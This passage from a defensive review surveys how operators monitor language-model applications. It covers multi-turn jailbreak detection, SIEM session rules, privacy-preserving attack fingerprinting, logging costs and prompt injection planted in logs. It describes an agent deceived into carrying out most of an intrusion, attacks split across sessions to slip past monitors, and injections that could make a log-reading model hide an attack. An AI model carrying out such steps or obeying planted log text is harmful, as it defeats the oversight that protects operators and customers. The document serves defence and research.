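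### Attacks spread over turns and sessions

An attacker can also spread a malicious query over several turns or sessions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, distinguishes monitors that inspect a single turn, a whole conversation, or several linked conversations. The purpose of some attacks is clear only from the whole conversation. In other attacks, the attacker splits a forbidden goal into parts, pursues each in a separate session and combines the answers elsewhere, so a monitor has to link the sessions to detect the goal.

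Azarafrooz cites a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Over many sessions, the attackers convinced an AI agent that it was doing authorised security testing. The agent then carried out roughly 80% to 90% of the intrusion, whose individual steps looked harmless.

Most defences against multi-turn attacks discard what they have learned when a conversation ends, according to *Magnet* (2026). Even within a conversation, a gateway often can't make full use of the history. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) explains that gateways rely on patterns and statistics instead of asking a language model to judge each request, because that would add 100 to 500 milliseconds and a fee, and an attacker might inject prompts into the judge too.

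High scores for multi-turn detectors can be misleading. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) described each conversation by its path through an embedding space, and simple classifiers using these features separated attacks from harmless chats almost perfectly. But the features included the number of turns, which largely explained the result. A shop using such a detector might flag customers for having long conversations.

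Azarafrooz tested detection across sessions with two sets of 54 scenarios. The second set includes 12 attacks that can't be recognised from any one session. One detector judged each session separately, and another gave a model every incoming prompt from all the sessions in order. Both had detection rates only about half as high on the second set as on the first, although the full log fitted easily within the model's input limit. A third detector, which gave the same model only the 50 fragments it ranked as most suspicious, was the only one whose detection rate held up. Choosing what to keep therefore seems to matter as much as keeping more, though the test was small and used only Claude models, with prompts that hadn't been optimised.

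Azarafrooz also gives a mathematical argument for examining incoming prompts before later logs. Let *G* be the attacker's goal, *P* the prompts, *E* what the system does and *L* the logs. If each depends only on the one before it, then

I(*G*; *P*) ≥ I(*G*; *E*) ≥ I(*G*; *L*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing can lose information about the goal but can't add any. This is sound for an attacker who acts only through prompts. With a poisoned review, however, the goal enters through the retrieved text, and the customer's question reveals nothing about it. The inequality then holds only if *P* includes the retrieved text. It also concerns what the attacker wanted, and an operator needs later records to find out whether the attack worked.

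### Session rules in a security monitoring system

Many organisations already use a security information and event management (SIEM) platform to collect logs from different systems and apply rules across them. Such a rule can count failed logins, for example, which Ma's request-by-request detector couldn't do. In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems* (*Electronics*, May 2026), Alshammari and Alsaleh extended this to language models. They put a gateway in front of Phi-3 Mini, a small model, and used it to send a structured record of every exchange to Elastic's SIEM platform. The record includes the session, a hashed user identifier, timings, token counts, any refusal, and the source of any retrieved text.

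Four rules look for patterns within a 60-second window. The last column shows how many attacks each rule caught that a keyword filter at the gateway missed.

| Rule | Condition for an alert | Attacks added |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword burst | More than three phrases typical of attempts to override instructions in one session | 28 |
| Refusal deviation | A session's refusal rate more than two standard deviations from normal | 41 |
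| Token spike | A token count more than 1.5 times the recent median | 7 |
| Source anomaly | A high-risk source, such as a document linked to earlier attacks, in more than two sessions | 5 |

The test used 900 malicious prompts from CySecBench, divided equally among five types, including injections in retrieved documents. It also used 200 harmless prompts from Stanford Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The keyword filter caught 486 attacks (54.0%) and flagged six harmless prompts (3%). Adding the four rules raised the number of attacks caught to 567 (63.0%). The reported precision implies that the filter and rules together flagged about 14 harmless prompts (7%).

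The researchers then added a one-class support vector machine, which learns what normal exchanges look like and flags unusual ones. They trained it on 1,200 harmless exchanges, each described by seven numbers such as token count and response time. It caught another 162 attacks, for a total of 729 (81.0%), and false positives rose to 22 (11%).

Session-level correlation added nine percentage points, and a model that examined one exchange at a time added twice as much. The nine-point gain is weak evidence about real multi-turn attacks, because the test data were individual prompts, and Alshammari and Alsaleh don't explain how they grouped the prompts into sessions.

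The rules helped least with retrieved data. The keyword filter missed about 87 injections in documents, and the source rule added only five detections. That rule fires only when a source already known to be risky appears in at least three sessions within a minute. If one customer an hour retrieves the poisoned review, the rule will never fire.

Two other figures in the study need correcting. Alshammari and Alsaleh report that the "attack success rate" fell from 46% to 19%, but these numbers are the shares of attacks that the detectors missed. The researchers appear to count every missed attack as a success, even if Phi-3 Mini refused it. They also estimate that an 11% false-positive rate on 10,000 queries a day would produce about 110 false alerts a month. If nearly all the queries are harmless, the correct figure is about 1,100 a day. Reviewing that many alerts would take 275 hours a day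 at their assumed 15 minutes each.

Any time window can also split one attack in two. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) set up a storage folder of fake company files that no legitimate program uses, and had an AI agent investigate anyone who accessed it. Their system treats activity as one session until 15 minutes pass without an event. In one of ten test scenarios, the intruder listed the files, waited 20 minutes and then downloaded some. The agent reported these as two unrelated incidents. A longer window would have kept the events together, but it would have delayed every report and still failed on a longer gap.

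Manivannan and Alharthi propose a later step that would score whether two sessions belong together:

score = *w*₁ × matching identity + *w*₂ × e^(−*g*/*H*) + *w*₃ × plausible sequence + *w*₄ × shared files,

where *g* is the gap between the sessions, *H* is the longest gap considered, and the weights *w* set how much each clue counts. Listing files and then downloading them would score higher on sequence than listing them twice. They have not yet built this step or chosen the weights.

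### Comparing attacks without sharing prompts

Some services can't pool their records at all. A company may run a chat assistant and an email assistant under separate privacy rules that forbid them to exchange users' prompts. One may block an attack that the other has been receiving for months. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe a method developed at Microsoft that lets such services compare attacks through fingerprints:

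1. A service's own detector flags a prompt, and software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders.
2. An embedding model turns the redacted text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, 768 of them in one version.
3. BinaryShield reduces each number to a single bit: 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise.
4. It flips some of the bits at random. Each bit keeps its value with probability e^α / (e^α + 1), where a smaller α means more privacy. At α = 2, about 12% of the bits flip, or roughly 92 of 768.
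5. The service sends the resulting fingerprint to the others, along with details that aren't private, such as which tools the model used.
6. Each recipient makes fingerprints of its own logged prompts in the same way and counts the bits that differ. A small enough difference is a match, and the recipient reports back only the number of matches.

The fingerprint keeps a rough version of the prompt's meaning, so a reworded attack can still match. It loses the exact wording and the size of each number. The service that sent the fingerprint can learn that another service received three similar prompts, but not what those prompts contained.

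To test the matching, Gill and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase attack prompts and paired each prompt with its paraphrase. For comparison, they paired harmless prompts that were unrelated to each other. At α = 2, BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older fingerprinting method. Both were nearly perfect with ten or fewer words changed. But unrelated prompts are easy to tell apart, and the test doesn't measure how often an attack would match a harmless question on the same subject.

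A second test hid the attacks in a log of up to 100,000 entries, most of them real conversations with a chatbot. BinaryShield ranked the right match first in 79.2% of searches, compared with 85.3% for ordinary embeddings without any privacy protection. The right match was among the first five in 92.9% and 96.5% of searches respectively. Results at other privacy settings, from a log of 50,000 entries, show how quickly the fingerprints lose their value as more bits flip:

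| α | Bits flipped | Right match ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 14.2% |
| 1 | 27% | 44.1% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary embeddings | None | 86.0% |

The privacy parameter α limits what each bit of a fingerprint reveals, but a fingerprint has hundreds of bits. If two possible prompts differ in 100 bits before the random flips, the combined limit at α = 2 is 100 × 2 = 200, so one prompt could be up to e^200 times more likely than the other to produce a given fingerprint. The guarantee is therefore practically meaningless for the prompt as a whole, and most of the protection must come from redaction and the difficulty of turning signs back into text. Gill and colleagues did not test attacks that try to reconstruct the prompt, and they had no public data to test whether matching tools or regions would improve the results.

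A service shares an attack's fingerprint only after detecting the attack, so sharing doesn't help if every detector misses it. One detection can help the other services find earlier attempts in their own logs, which is useful when an attacker has been trying the services one after another. The test attacks came from a public collection of jailbreak prompts, so it's unclear how well the method would match an injection that takes up two sentences of a long review.

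### Logging every stage and what it costs

In a February 2026 position paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that operators should log every stage of an AI application and plan for some attacks to succeed. A filter that checks one input or one action can't connect a retrieved document with a tool call several steps later, and testing before release mostly covers the attacks that testers thought of. The paper proposes monitoring AI applications as they run and investigating when something goes wrong, as conventional security teams already do with machines.

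For prompt injection, Zhang and colleagues suggest recording where in the prompt the application inserted outside text, since models may give more weight to instructions near the end. They also suggest tracking which documents repeatedly appear in requests that end in a safety violation. For attacks that last beyond one session, they would log who wrote each entry in an assistant's long-term memory and which entries each reply used. An investigator could then trace a bad answer to the session in which someone planted a false memory.

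The most useful records are often the most sensitive. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its logging software stores the customer's full card number and security code in plain text, where staff who have no reason to see them can read them. To limit such leaks, the researchers recommend measuring what share of sensitive fields the software masks before storage, scanning caches for secrets and recording who reads the logs. However, masking can also remove evidence. If a shop masks bank account numbers, an investigator can't see from the log that a refund went to the wrong account.

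Collecting the evidence in one platform makes access to that platform more valuable to a thief or a curious employee. Alshammari and Alsaleh's system hashes user identifiers but retains complete questions and answers, which may still identify the user.

Gill and colleagues estimate that, for 100 million queries a day across ten services, storing 30 days of ordinary embeddings would take about 7.1 terabytes per service, while BinaryShield's fingerprints would take 111 gigabytes. Neither figure includes the prompts themselves. Alshammari and Alsaleh put the cloud infrastructure costs for their much smaller system at $400 to $600 a month, excluding SIEM licences, long-term storage, data transfer and analysts' time.

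Analysing the logs also takes time. Zhang and colleagues suggest running lightweight fixed checks on everything and using a language model only for risky or ambiguous cases.

### Attacker-written text in the logs

Logs often contain text that an attacker wrote. *LogJack* (2026) points out that an error message usually includes the customer input that caused the error, so a user with no special access can put text into a company's cloud logs. If a language model reads those logs to look for attacks, the text may work as an indirect injection against that model. AgentSight's judging model reads records of this kind.

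*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested such injections on GPT-4o mini as it analysed synthetic logs. They succeeded 26.6% of the time on average without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence tested. Newer models may resist better, but even a low success rate matters when a successful injection can hide the attack under investigation. Azarafrooz warns of a further risk in combining sessions, which is that turns that are harmless in their own sessions can form an injection once a detector joins them into one log for a model to read.

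Manivannan and Alharthi designed their decoy system with this problem in mind. They divide each log entry into fields that the cloud provider derives from the authenticated request, such as the time, source address and account, and fields that the client supplies. The client-supplied fields are the name of the requested file and the user agent, a short text that identifies the client program. An intruder can write almost anything in either, and the provider records it unchanged. A decoy increases the exposure because it attracts intruders, who can leave text that a defender's model will read.

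The prototype uses only provider-derived fields to group events into sessions, so an intruder can't change the grouping by choosing a clever file name. That is the only one of the proposed safeguards against injection that the researchers built. They specify four more but did not implement them:

- The system would shorten client-supplied text and neutralise special characters before storing it.
- The code that links sessions would use only hashes of that text.
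- The model's prompt would place the text in a marked region and identify it as data.
- The finished report would display the text in a form that can't alter the document's layout.

Each of the agent's tools runs with its own narrow permissions, which limit what a hijacked agent could do but wouldn't stop it from writing a false report.

The system fully reconstructed nine of the ten scenarios, and its developers, who scored the results themselves, found no unsupported claims in the reports. But none of the scenarios included an injection, so the results provide no evidence that the agent would resist one. Manivannan and Alharthi say the missing safeguards must be in place before real use. They propose testing the safeguards by placing instructions in file names and user agents and checking whether the model follows them or makes an unintended tool call. They add that the planted text should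 still appear word for word in the report, because removing it would destroy evidence of the attack.
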